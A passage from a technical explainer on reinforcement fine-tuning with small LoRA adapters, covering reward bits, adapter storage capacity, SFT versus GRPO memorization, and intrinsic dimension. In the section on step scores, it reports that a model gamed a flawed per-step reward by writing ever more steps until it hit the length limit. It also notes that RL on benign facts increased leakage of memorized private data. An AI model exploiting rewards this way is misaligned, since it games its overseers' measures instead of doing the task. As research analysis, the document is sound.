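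Their second step explains how training finds the useful part. Suppose some of the model's answers to Natalia's problem open with a greeting that has no connection with getting 72. In one group of eight, the correct answers may happen to contain the greeting, so training makes it more likely. In the next group, the wrong answers may contain it, so training makes it less likely. Over many fresh samples these changes cancel, while the changes that favor halving 48 accumulate. SFT can't filter out the greeting this way, because a worked solution comes without a reward or failed attempts to compare it with. The model has to treat the greeting and the arithmetic as equally important, and it uses storage on both.

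The filter works by correlation, so it also keeps habits that accompany success without causing it. If the model's correct answers tend to be longer, training will reinforce length whether or not length helps.

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that SFT needs more trainable parameters because it has to absorb more irrelevant bits. Their experimental results are consistent with this. On GSM8K with 120 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT 84%, from a baseline of 76%. However, part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar style of the SFT solutions. The theoretical argument assumes that the SFT examples are correct answers sampled from the model itself, but the experiment used given answers that the model had not written. Morris and colleagues note that the outcome may change when a model trains on its own outputs.

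Morris and colleagues also write that reinforcement learning makes "more information-dense updates" than SFT. They are comparing the accuracy gained per trained parameter, whereas Schulman's thousandfold deficit is in the information received per token processed. A run can receive few bits per token and still gain a lot of accuracy per parameter if nearly all of those bits concern the task. Morris and colleagues use the word "information" loosely, because they measured accuracy and parameter counts, not bits.

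### Feedback with more than one bit

Developers can also give feedback that is more detailed than right or wrong. If the amount of information to be stored determines the required adapter size, more detailed feedback should require larger adapters, so training with such feedback would test the whole argument.

The simplest way to put more information into a reward is to grade it. If a program reports how many of ten tests a piece of code passes, the reward has eleven possible values and can carry up to about 3.5 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

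Process rewards score each step of the reasoning. The solution to Natalia's problem has about three steps, so marking each one right or wrong could supply up to about three bits. At the extreme, marking every token of a $T$-token answer could supply up to $T$ bits.

On-policy distillation comes close to this limit. The student, the model in training, writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model then reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

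$$r_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave "twice" in Natalia's problem a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the reward for that token is about −5.6 bits. The reward is zero for words to which both models give the same probability. Under GRPO, every token in that answer received the same −0.58. In one of Lu's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from the text before it.

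Lu measured how much faster such feedback works. He trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning with a rank-128 adapter, then used the result as the teacher and the original base model as the student. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

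If the number of bits per episode determined the speed of learning, answers of thousands of tokens should have given a much larger speedup. One reason for the smaller figure is that the teacher's signals are repetitive. The teacher differed from the student only by what reinforcement learning had taught it, so thousands of token scores reflected the same few changes. Another experiment supports this explanation. Lu distilled on a single calculus problem for 20 steps of 256 answers each, and the student roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024. Right-or-wrong rewards on one problem soon stop providing new information, because the only thing left to find is its answer.

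This repetition weakens the prediction about adapter size. An adapter has to store the new behavior only once, however many times it appears in the training data. Distillation should need a larger adapter only if the teacher contains much information that the student lacks.

### Testing whether richer feedback needs larger adapters

Gernitis tested the prediction directly. He trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with three signals: a right-or-wrong reward on the final answer, a score from a second model for each reasoning step, and distillation from the larger Qwen3-8B. For each signal he compared five adapter ranks with full fine-tuning, using the same GRPO code and three random seeds. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent.

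| Adapter rank | Final answer | Step scores (at their peak) | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| 16 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| 64 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| 256 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3 | 48.3 | 42.0 |

Higher ranks did not visibly help under any of the signals. Gernitis concludes that the information in the reward does not determine how large an adapter must be, and that training stability matters more.

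The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. The test set had 100 problems, which by Gernitis's estimate makes each accuracy uncertain by about 5 points, so a modest effect of rank would not show. The runs were also too short to fill the adapters. Distillation scored at most 1,600 answers of 1,536 tokens, or about 2.5 million tokens. Even if every token supplied a full bit with no repetition, the total would be roughly what a rank-1 adapter on this model can hold, given about a million parameters at two bits each. The larger adapters had spare capacity, so the storage argument predicts little or no difference between ranks here. A test that could refute the argument would need much longer distillation runs and a teacher that has much more information than the student.

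The step scores failed for a different reason. Accuracy peaked between training steps 20 and 40, then fell to zero at every rank and under full fine-tuning. The program treated every line break as the end of a step and added up the scores of all the steps that followed, so the advantages grew to about nine times their normal size. The model learned to write more and more steps until it reached the length limit without stating an answer. Step scores can supply more bits, but some of those bits reward the wrong behavior. A reward for intermediate steps also failed completely in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*.

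Lu's larger runs provide some indirect evidence about rank. After SFT on 400,000 examples, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on AIME 2024. After about 150 more steps of on-policy distillation, the gap was 6%. If targets at every token were hardest for small adapters to fit, distillation should have widened the gap. The remaining 6% may be left over from SFT, so it is hard to say whether distillation alone would have needed a higher rank.

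Another approach is to measure how far the weights move when no adapter limits them. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) compared models before and after on-policy distillation. In its closest comparison with SFT, distillation changed the weights by 0.049% of their overall size, and SFT changed them by 0.83%. Under distillation, 83% of the individual weights moved by less than 0.00001, compared with 27% under SFT. Both methods supply a target at every token, so the density of the feedback cannot explain why the SFT changes were so much larger. The more likely cause is who wrote the text, since under distillation the student trains on its own answers. In a control experiment in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), updating on fewer of the tokens did not alter how the rank of the weight changes evolved during training, but mixing in right-or-wrong rewards did.

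These measurements do not determine how many bits the training stored. The size of a weight change also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and even a very small change can encode a lot of information if it is precise enough.

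## How many bits an adapter can store

Whether a small adapter can store what a model learns from rewards depends on how many bits each trainable parameter can hold. The number format limits this to at most 16 bits for a 16-bit parameter, so the 3 million parameters of the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold at most 48 million bits at 16-bit precision. Gradient descent uses only a small part of this capacity. Most measurements on whole models give 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and adapters store somewhat less.

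### Measuring storage with random tokens

A model can write out a sentence from its training data without having stored it, because general ability in English or arithmetic may be enough to produce the same words. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random tokens. They drew each token independently from a list of 2,048, so no sequence helps predict another, and a model can predict a sequence better than chance only by storing part of it.

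They count the stored bits by compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns a model's probabilities into a code in which a sequence $x$ takes $\ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$ bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the sequence. A model that knows nothing about the sequence needs $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits for each random token, or 704 bits for a sequence of 64. Suppose that after training the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half. That token now takes 1 bit, so the weights must contain the other 10. For the whole sequence, the number of stored bits is

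$$m(x) = \max(0,\; 704 - \ell(x)).$$

The researchers add up $m(x)$ over the training set to get the total for one model and one dataset, then repeat this with larger and larger datasets. The total rises at first, because a model with free space stores nearly everything, and levels off when the space runs out. The highest total is the model's storage capacity.

### Estimates for whole models

Thinking Machines Lab's figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from a test with invented facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made up as many as 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These attributes contain about 47 bits per person, including 16 for the birth date. They put the attributes into short biographies with varied wording and trained models of many sizes from scratch on these biographies. They used each model's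 accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. After enough training, the result was close to 2 bits per parameter for every architecture they tried.

The models needed about 1,000 encounters with each fact to reach full capacity. After 100 encounters, they stored only 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Irrelevant text reduced capacity more. When seven of every eight training tokens came from text without useful facts, models that met each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without that text. Ten times as many encounters recovered most of the loss. This could matter for reinforcement fine-tuning, since most of the bits in a sampled answer concern phrasing. However, Allen-Zhu and Li used supervised training, whereas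 in reinforcement fine-tuning chance variations in phrasing partly cancel over many samples.

Morris and colleagues found a higher figure using random tokens. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps each, and measured 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most. They are of the same order as older theoretical results, which put the limit for single-layer networks at 2 bits per parameter.

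*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they have stored, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same procedure with random labels but found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, so the figure depends on the model and on the kind of data.

### Measurements on adapters

None of these experiments used an adapter. An adapter's parameters can affect the output only through a frozen network that pretraining shaped for other purposes, so they might store less. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) set out to measure this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, partly out of concern for privacy. People share adapters trained on confidential data such as clinical notes, and an adapter's storage capacity limits how much of that data it can reveal.

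They pretrained a small language model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, froze it, and trained adapters on random sequences for up to 256,000 steps. As with whole models, the number of bits an adapter stored levelled off as the dataset grew. After 128,000 steps, a rank-16 adapter had stored 620,000 bits from a dataset of 1.4 million bits, 620,000 from one of 2.9 million, and 653,000 from one of 5.8 million. Every adapter saved less than a quarter of a bit per sequence on random sequences outside the training set, so the stored bits were specific to the training data.

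The adapters also differed in their location in the network. A language model has attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The table gives the bits stored per trainable parameter after a short and a long training run.

| What was trained | Trainable parameters | After 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
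|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 2,200,000 | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning, 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

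Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision, which suggests that the method is sound. The LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Prompt tuning, which trains vectors placed before the input and leaves the network's weights unchanged, stored about a sixteenth as much as a LoRA adapter of the same size. Capacity therefore depends on both the number of trainable parameters and what those parameters do.

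Higher-rank adapters stored more bits per parameter. The rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many parameters as the rank-1 adapter but stored about 23 times as many bits (about 670,000 versus 29,000). The one-bit argument relies most on rank 1, which stored the fewest bits per parameter of the adapters that covered all layers.

At about 37,000 parameters, an adapter on the MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained Alibaba model with half a billion parameters, where the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. Attention adapters on this model were sensitive to the learning rate and stored nothing at a higher rate, so better settings might narrow the gap. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter can change the model's state at a position directly, while an attention adapter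 has to work through averages over earlier positions. Thinking Machines Lab also found that attention-only adapters learned less well than MLP-only adapters of the same size.

### What the frozen model contributes

An adapter might store more on a pretrained model because it can use features the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues tested this by attaching the same rank-16 adapter to a network with random weights. After 64,000 steps, the adapter had stored 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the model pretrained on Wikipedia text.

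Most of this difference came from one fixed quantity. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. In the random network, the highest score that any token could reach was about 3.8, while the scores of the other 2,047 tokens stayed near zero. The highest possible probability was then

$$\frac{e^{3.8}}{e^{3.8} + 2047} \approx 0.02.$$

A token with a probability of 0.02 still takes about 5.5 bits to encode, so the adapter could save at most half of the 11 bits, however well it had stored the sequence. Tan and colleagues then added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores. With this change, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained model.

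One possible reason for the pretrained model's slight disadvantage is its bias toward English-like text. Because of this bias, it assigned a random sequence 1,165 bits on average, far above the 704 bits of a uniform guess. An adapter has to undo the bias before the measure counts anything as stored. For real training data, the bias would usually help.

Random networks did worse in earlier experiments. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the embeddings, the tables that represent tokens as lists of numbers, and found that they stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.9 when all weights were trainable. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), a pretrained GPT-2 with only 1,000 free parameters memorized random data, but a randomly initialized model could not do so efficiently. A fixed output scale may explain part of the second result, though the two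 setups differ in other ways too.

The random network has no knowledge of language, yet an adapter on it can hold as many bits as one on a pretrained model. An adapter's capacity therefore does not indicate whether fine-tuning will succeed at a task such as mathematics.

### How far the measurements reach

All these readings are lower bounds, and they were still rising when training ended. On the 2.2-million-parameter model, doubling training from 128,000 to 256,000 steps raised them by 2 to 7%, with the largest gains for the rank-1 and attention-only adapters. Readings after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34% below the final ones.

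The largest model that Tan and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Rank-1 adapters stored 2.00 bits per parameter on this model and 2.22 on Qwen2.5-0.5B after 16,000 steps. Longer training on the smaller model raised this to 2.53. Adapters on Pythia, an older family of open models, stored only 0.73 to 1.32 bits per parameter, partly because the smaller Pythia models initially made much more confident wrong predictions about random tokens. The experiments on pretrained models were single runs, so there is no estimate of how much the results vary by chance.

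When a dataset was much too large for an adapter, the measured capacity sometimes dropped to zero. The adapter had learned a little about every sequence, but the formula counts only sequences whose loss is below 704 bits, and none had reached that threshold.

### The sums for MATH and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A figure for bits per parameter lets us express both sides of the comparison in *LoRA Without Regret* in bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can store 6 million bits, about 19 times the 320,000 bits that the rewards in the MATH run can provide.

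DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes, in groups of 16, provide up to 5.3 million bits, and the same adapter could store only 1.1 times that amount. The next table gives both calculations for a range of measured capacities.

| Bits per parameter | Source of the figure | Capacity of 3 million parameters | Multiple of the MATH run | Multiple of the R1-Zero run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Random labels, whole models | 2.4 million bits | 7.5 | 0.45 |
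| 2.0 | Invented facts, whole models | 6.0 million bits | 19 | 1.1 |
| 2.4 | Random tokens, rank-1 adapter | 7.2 million bits | 22 | 1.3 |
| 3.6 | Random tokens, whole models | 10.8 million bits | 34 | 2.0 |

The conclusion for MATH does not depend on exactly how many bits each parameter stores, because 0.11 bits per parameter would be enough to fit all 320,000 bits. If each problem has a single correct answer, the 32 rewards for one problem carry at most about 5 bits, so the adapter needs even less capacity.

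Thinking Machines Lab cautions that the 2-bit figure describes very long training, not the speed of learning. A rank-1 adapter can still fill up fairly quickly. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter with 550,000 parameters had stored about 870,000 random bits after 2,000 steps, more than twice the MATH total in less than a fifth of the parameters. But each step gave the adapter the correct token at every position, so the result does not show that policy gradients can store information in an adapter equally fast.

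The calculation for R1-Zero is less clear, partly because a rank-1 adapter for that model would have more than 3 million parameters. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is far larger than Llama-3.1-8B, and an adapter's parameter count grows with the number and width of the weight matrices. Thinking Machines Lab also predicted only that a low-rank adapter would be enough, not necessarily one of rank 1. Even on Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-8 adapter would hold at least 48 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, nine times the R1-Zero total.

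One bit per episode is also too low a limit for this run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward that adds two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the prescribed tags. If each score is 0 or 1, the sum has three possible values and can carry up to 1.58 bits. The limit for the whole run would then be 8.4 million bits, more than the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

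The actual amount was probably much smaller. The format score carries almost no information once the model uses the tags reliably, and the accuracy score carries less information when the pass rate is not one half. If every question had a single correct answer, the 16 rewards for a question would distinguish at most 17 outcomes, or about 4.1 bits. The accuracy scores of the whole run would then carry at most 1.4 million bits. This lower limit does not apply to the coding problems in the training, which DeepSeek scored by running test cases.

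### What supervised and reinforcement training actually store

An ordinary training run doesn't necessarily use an adapter's full capacity. To measure how much each method uses, Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct using SFT and using GRPO. Both methods made three passes over the same 2,000 prompts. GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt and gave a reward of 1 if the first line began with the correct answer.

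The task was three-digit addition. The base model solved 77% of held-out problems. SFT raised this to between 93.5 and 96.0%, and GRPO to 94.0%, so the two methods could be compared at about the same accuracy.

Real tasks have no exact figure like 704 bits to measure against. Tan and colleagues therefore calculated how many fewer bits it took to encode the training answers with the fine-tuned model, then subtracted the same saving on 2,000 unseen additions. Learning to add reduces the bits for both sets of answers, while storing particular examples reduces them only for the training answers. Because one set might be easier than the other, they repeated the measurement with control adapters trained on 2,000 different additions.

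The SFT adapters compressed their training answers by 215 bits more than unseen answers. The gap for their controls was 22 bits, which leaves about 193 bits specific to the training examples. For GRPO the gaps were 113 and 55 bits, a difference of about 57. SFT therefore stored roughly three times as much as GRPO, though this ratio is imprecise because the SFT controls alone varied by 36 bits between random seeds.

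Both amounts are tiny compared with the more than 4 million bits this adapter could hold at 2 bits per parameter. The 48,000 rewards of the GRPO run could have carried up to 48,000 bits. The measure doesn't count anything the adapter learned about addition in general, but the base model needed little improvement there.

### Secrets that the model never guesses

The difference between the methods was much sharper in a second task. The model had to read one field, such as an employee's ID number, from an invented personnel record in the prompt. The researchers planted secrets among these records. The answers to the secrets appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the model could give them only from what the adapter had stored. For example, one secret was the code of user80400, which was 49.

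| Planted secret | Information in each | Share stored by SFT | Share stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit code | 6.6 bits | 92% | 0% |
| Eight-digit number | 26.4 bits | 60% | 0% |

Under SFT, the adapter stored more bits of a number that occurred more often in the training set. When an eight-digit number occurred once, so that the model saw it three times, the adapter stored 4.5 of its 26.4 bits. When a number occurred 16 times, the adapter stored 23.8 bits. Both methods answered every ordinary question about unseen records correctly, so storing the secret numbers did not help SFT with the task.

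GRPO failed on the secrets for the same reason the model in the guessing game learned slowly. Before training, the model needed about 9.1 bits to encode a two-digit secret, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.2%. For a secret that occurred 64 times in the training set, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, so about three should have been right. The actual number was between 0 and 10. GRPO never sampled the correct eight-digit number, and a reward that is always 0 leaves the weights unchanged.

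The zeros in the table leave out a small effect. The code length of the most repeated two-digit secrets fell from 9.1 to 8.9 bits on average, and by 0.48 bits for the secret that the model had guessed ten times. Nothing counts as stored until the length drops below 6.6 bits, the code length of a random guess among a hundred codes. The learning rate may also explain part of the difference between the methods. SFT used a rate ten times as high as GRPO, and GRPO had a penalty for moving away from the base model. Tan and colleagues chose standard settings for each method, and they note that GRPO could store more with longer training or a different reward.

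### Why reinforcement learning stores answers it often samples

On the addition task, GRPO stored something about individual examples, although no target answer entered its update directly. The update multiplies the advantage by the gradient of a complete sampled answer, which depends on every digit the model wrote. If six of eight answers are right, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of about +0.58 and raises the probability of all its tokens, much as SFT would with a worked example. Over three passes, the model samples 24 answers to each problem, so GRPO can reinforce the correct digits many times.

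This does not conflict with the limit on what a reward can carry. If the model gives the correct sum a probability of 0.77, it lacks only $-\log_2 0.77 \approx 0.38$ bits of information about the answer, and a success at that pass rate supplies exactly that amount. The model provides the digits, and the reward only has to confirm them. For an eight-digit secret, a success would supply all 26 bits, but the model would practically never guess it.

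The prompts also supply information, which the count of reward bits leaves out. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on public mathematics questions. They gave it only the opening of its usual prompt format and sampled 100,000 continuations. The model wrote questions and answered them, and some of the questions matched training questions word for word. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability the model assigned to some training questions from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, a gain of about 20 bits.

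The policy gradient formula doesn't obviously explain this, since it trains the model to write answers and treats the question as given. Barbero and colleagues leave the mechanism open. They compared probabilities only for training questions, so part of the rise may come from a general shift toward questions of this kind. If the effect is real, the adapter needs space for the prompts as well as the rewards, and the one-bit limit doesn't apply to the prompts.

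Reinforcement learning can also expose information a model already stores without adding much new information. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that rewarding models for correct answers to harmless factual questions made them reveal more of the personal data they had memorized. Extraction of decoy data stayed flat, which suggests that the training made stored data easier to retrieve, rather than just making the models more likely to invent plausible details.

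## Intrinsic dimension: how many directions a task needs

The fourth premise of the one-bit argument is that an adapter with enough storage can learn the task. This assumes that some setting of the adapter's parameters produces a good model. Since 2018, researchers have studied this assumption by measuring a task's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of directions in weight space that training must be free to adjust to reach a chosen fraction of full performance.

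### Bits and directions

A 32-bit parameter has about 4 billion possible values, so it can hold 32 bits. Suppose this parameter multiplies a fixed list of weight changes, one for each weight in the model. Changing the parameter then moves the model along a straight line in weight space. If no good model lies on or near this line, no value of the parameter will help, however precise it is.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, explain the idea with a problem that has 1,000 weights. The first hundred weights must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are only ten constraints, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. If $D$ is the number of weights and $s$ the dimension of the set of solutions, the intrinsic dimension $d_{int}$ is what remains:

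$$D = d_{int} + s, \qquad 1000 = 10 + 990.$$

Now suppose that training may change the weights only along nine randomly chosen directions. Training then has nine adjustable numbers for ten equations, and with probability one it cannot satisfy all ten. This is true even though nine 32-bit numbers hold 288 bits, far more than the 33 or so needed to specify ten whole-number sums between 1 and 10. With a tenth direction, a solution exists.

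The numbers also need enough precision. If each of the ten had only two possible values, they would allow 1,024 settings, far fewer than the ten billion possible lists of ten sums. An adapter therefore needs enough bits and enough directions, and more of one does not make up for too little of the other. For example, the adapter that Tan and colleagues attached to a network with random weights had ample storage, but almost certainly no setting of it would have produced a good model.

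### Measuring the dimension

Nobody can count the constraints of a real task by hand, so Li and colleagues measured them by training. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\theta_d.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the list of $D$ starting weights, $P$ is a random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\theta_d$ is a list of $d$ trainable numbers that start at zero. Both $\theta_0$ and $P$ stay fixed. Each column of $P$ is a random direction, and the matching entry of $\theta_d$ sets how far the model moves along it. The researchers repeated the training with a larger $d$ each time until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

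They chose 90% because a target of 100% gave unstable results. Matching a well-tuned network could take nearly all $D$ directions. In other cases, restricting training to a few directions reduced overfitting, which raised performance slightly and made the measured dimension drop sharply. The table gives some of their results at 90%.

| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
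| Handwritten digits (MNIST), fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), fully connected network | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing the Atari game Pong | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

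Not every task had a low dimension. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network with 1.2 million weights was still well short of the 90% mark even when trained along 500,000 directions.

For a given task, network size had little effect on intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues compared 20 fully connected networks on the digits. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Extra weights mostly enlarged the set of solutions without adding constraints.

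One of their experiments separates bits from directions particularly well. They shuffled the labels of the 50,000 training digits, so that a network could get them right only by memorizing them. A network that needed 750 directions for the real labels needed 190,000 for the shuffled ones, about 250 times as many. Yet the maximum number of bits, counted in the way that the one-bit argument counts rewards, is the same in both cases. A label that names one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, which makes at most 166,000 bits for the whole set. The difference is that a single rule can predict most of the real labels and none of the shuffled ones. An upper limit on the information in the training signal therefore does not determine how many directions a task needs. (For shuffled labels, the researchers had to measure accuracy on the training set, since nothing learned from them applies to new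 digits.)

The last three rows of the table come from reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that earn more reward. The dimensions range from 4 to 6,000 and overlap with those of the supervised tasks, so reinforcement learning did not need consistently fewer directions. These small networks started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of the relevant abilities.

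### Fine-tuning in a few hundred directions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to language models by setting $\theta_0$ to the pretrained weights. They studied BERT and RoBERTa models with up to a few hundred million weights. For 1,000 directions in RoBERTa-Large, the matrix $P$ alone would have taken 1.42 terabytes of memory, so they used the Fastfood transform, which replaces $P$ with a product of a few simple random and fixed matrices that behaves like a large random matrix.

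In their two main tasks, the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000 pairs of questions. The researchers measured the dimension first with random directions alone, then with an added trainable scale for each layer, which they counted among the $d$ parameters.

| Model | MRPC, random directions | MRPC, with layer scales | QQP, random directions | QQP, with layer scales |
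|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on MRPC with 207 trainable numbers. Those numbers take up less than a kilobyte, and this version of the model can be rebuilt from them, the pretrained weights, and the random seed that generates the directions.

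Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell throughout, although the model never saw those tasks during pretraining, and it was lower for easier tasks. Larger models also tended to need fewer directions, a trend that Morris and colleagues later looked for in reinforcement fine-tuning with very small adapters. The existing models that Aghajanyan and colleagues compared also differed in their pretraining, so the effect of size is harder to isolate than the effect of pretraining within a single run.

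### Why so few directions can be enough

Training along a few random directions in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions would almost never reach a small region of good models. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* that if the good models filled only a ball whose radius was a tenth of its distance from the starting point, training would need about 99% of all directions to reach it. A task can have a low measured intrinsic dimension only if its good models form a region that is wide in most directions and narrow in a few.

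Cheng and colleagues describe this region with a quadratic approximation, in which the loss (the error that training reduces) rises like a bowl around the best solution. If $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the bowl in direction $i$, $R$ the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and $\varepsilon$ the excess loss that counts as good enough, a cautious estimate of the required dimension is

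$$d \approx \sum_{i} \frac{\lambda_i R^2}{\lambda_i R^2 + 2\varepsilon}.$$

Each direction adds a number between 0 and 1. A steep direction, where $\lambda_i R^2$ is 20 times $\varepsilon$, adds 0.91, and a flat one, where it is a fiftieth of $\varepsilon$, adds 0.01. Studies of trained networks commonly find a few steep directions and a great many nearly flat ones. The formula reproduces an earlier result by Larsen and colleagues.

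Under the formula, pretraining may lower the dimension by starting the model closer to a solution, which makes $R$ smaller and reduces every term in the sum. This fits the RoBERTa results, but Aghajanyan and colleagues did not measure distances or curvature, so it remains an interpretation. The dimension in the formula also depends on $\varepsilon$, so a stricter standard always requires more directions.

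### A bound on generalization

Aghajanyan and colleagues used the dimension to explain how a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn from a few thousand examples without merely memorizing them. For a model with $d$ trainable numbers and $m$ training examples, they state that with high probability

$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{error on training examples} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right).$$

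The total number of weights does not appear because a model trained in this way has a short description. If each of the $d$ numbers can take $q$ values, there are only $q^d$ possible fine-tuned models. The fewer there are, the less likely one of them is to fit the training examples by luck.

This argument gives $\sqrt{d \log q / m}$, where $d \log q$ is the number of bits in the description. Aghajanyan and colleagues treat $\log q$ as a constant and drop it, but it has a large effect on small datasets. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is about 0.24, but the full expression with 32-bit numbers is about 1.1, which puts no limit on an error rate because error rates can't exceed 1. For QQP, the two values are 0.05 and 0.22. These figures leave out the constant hidden in the $O$ notation.

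Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that the bound covers only models trained inside the random subspace, not ordinary fine-tuning, which can move in any direction. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) explores the idea that the path of ordinary fine-tuning also lies in a small subspace. Even if it does, training inside such a subspace may not work. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) cite work from 2025 in which gradients seemed to line up with a few steep directions, but training stalled when it was restricted to those directions.

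### From random directions to LoRA

These findings motivated LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced the following year. If a few hundred random directions are enough to adapt a model, a small set of well-chosen ones should work too, without the computation needed to project every update into the full weight space.

Low dimension and low rank are different properties, however. A random direction in weight space usually changes each weight matrix by a matrix of full rank, even though a single number controls it. A rank-1 adapter on one square matrix of width 4,096 has 8,192 parameters, 40 times as many as RoBERTa-Large needed for MRPC, but can only make changes of rank 1. The adapter's advantage is that training adjusts $A$ as well as $B$, so its subspace can turn toward the task. If $A$ stayed fixed at its random starting values, training $B$ would move the model within a fixed random subspace,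 much as $\theta_d$ does. The results of Li and of Aghajanyan made it plausible that small adapters would work, but did not establish what rank is enough.

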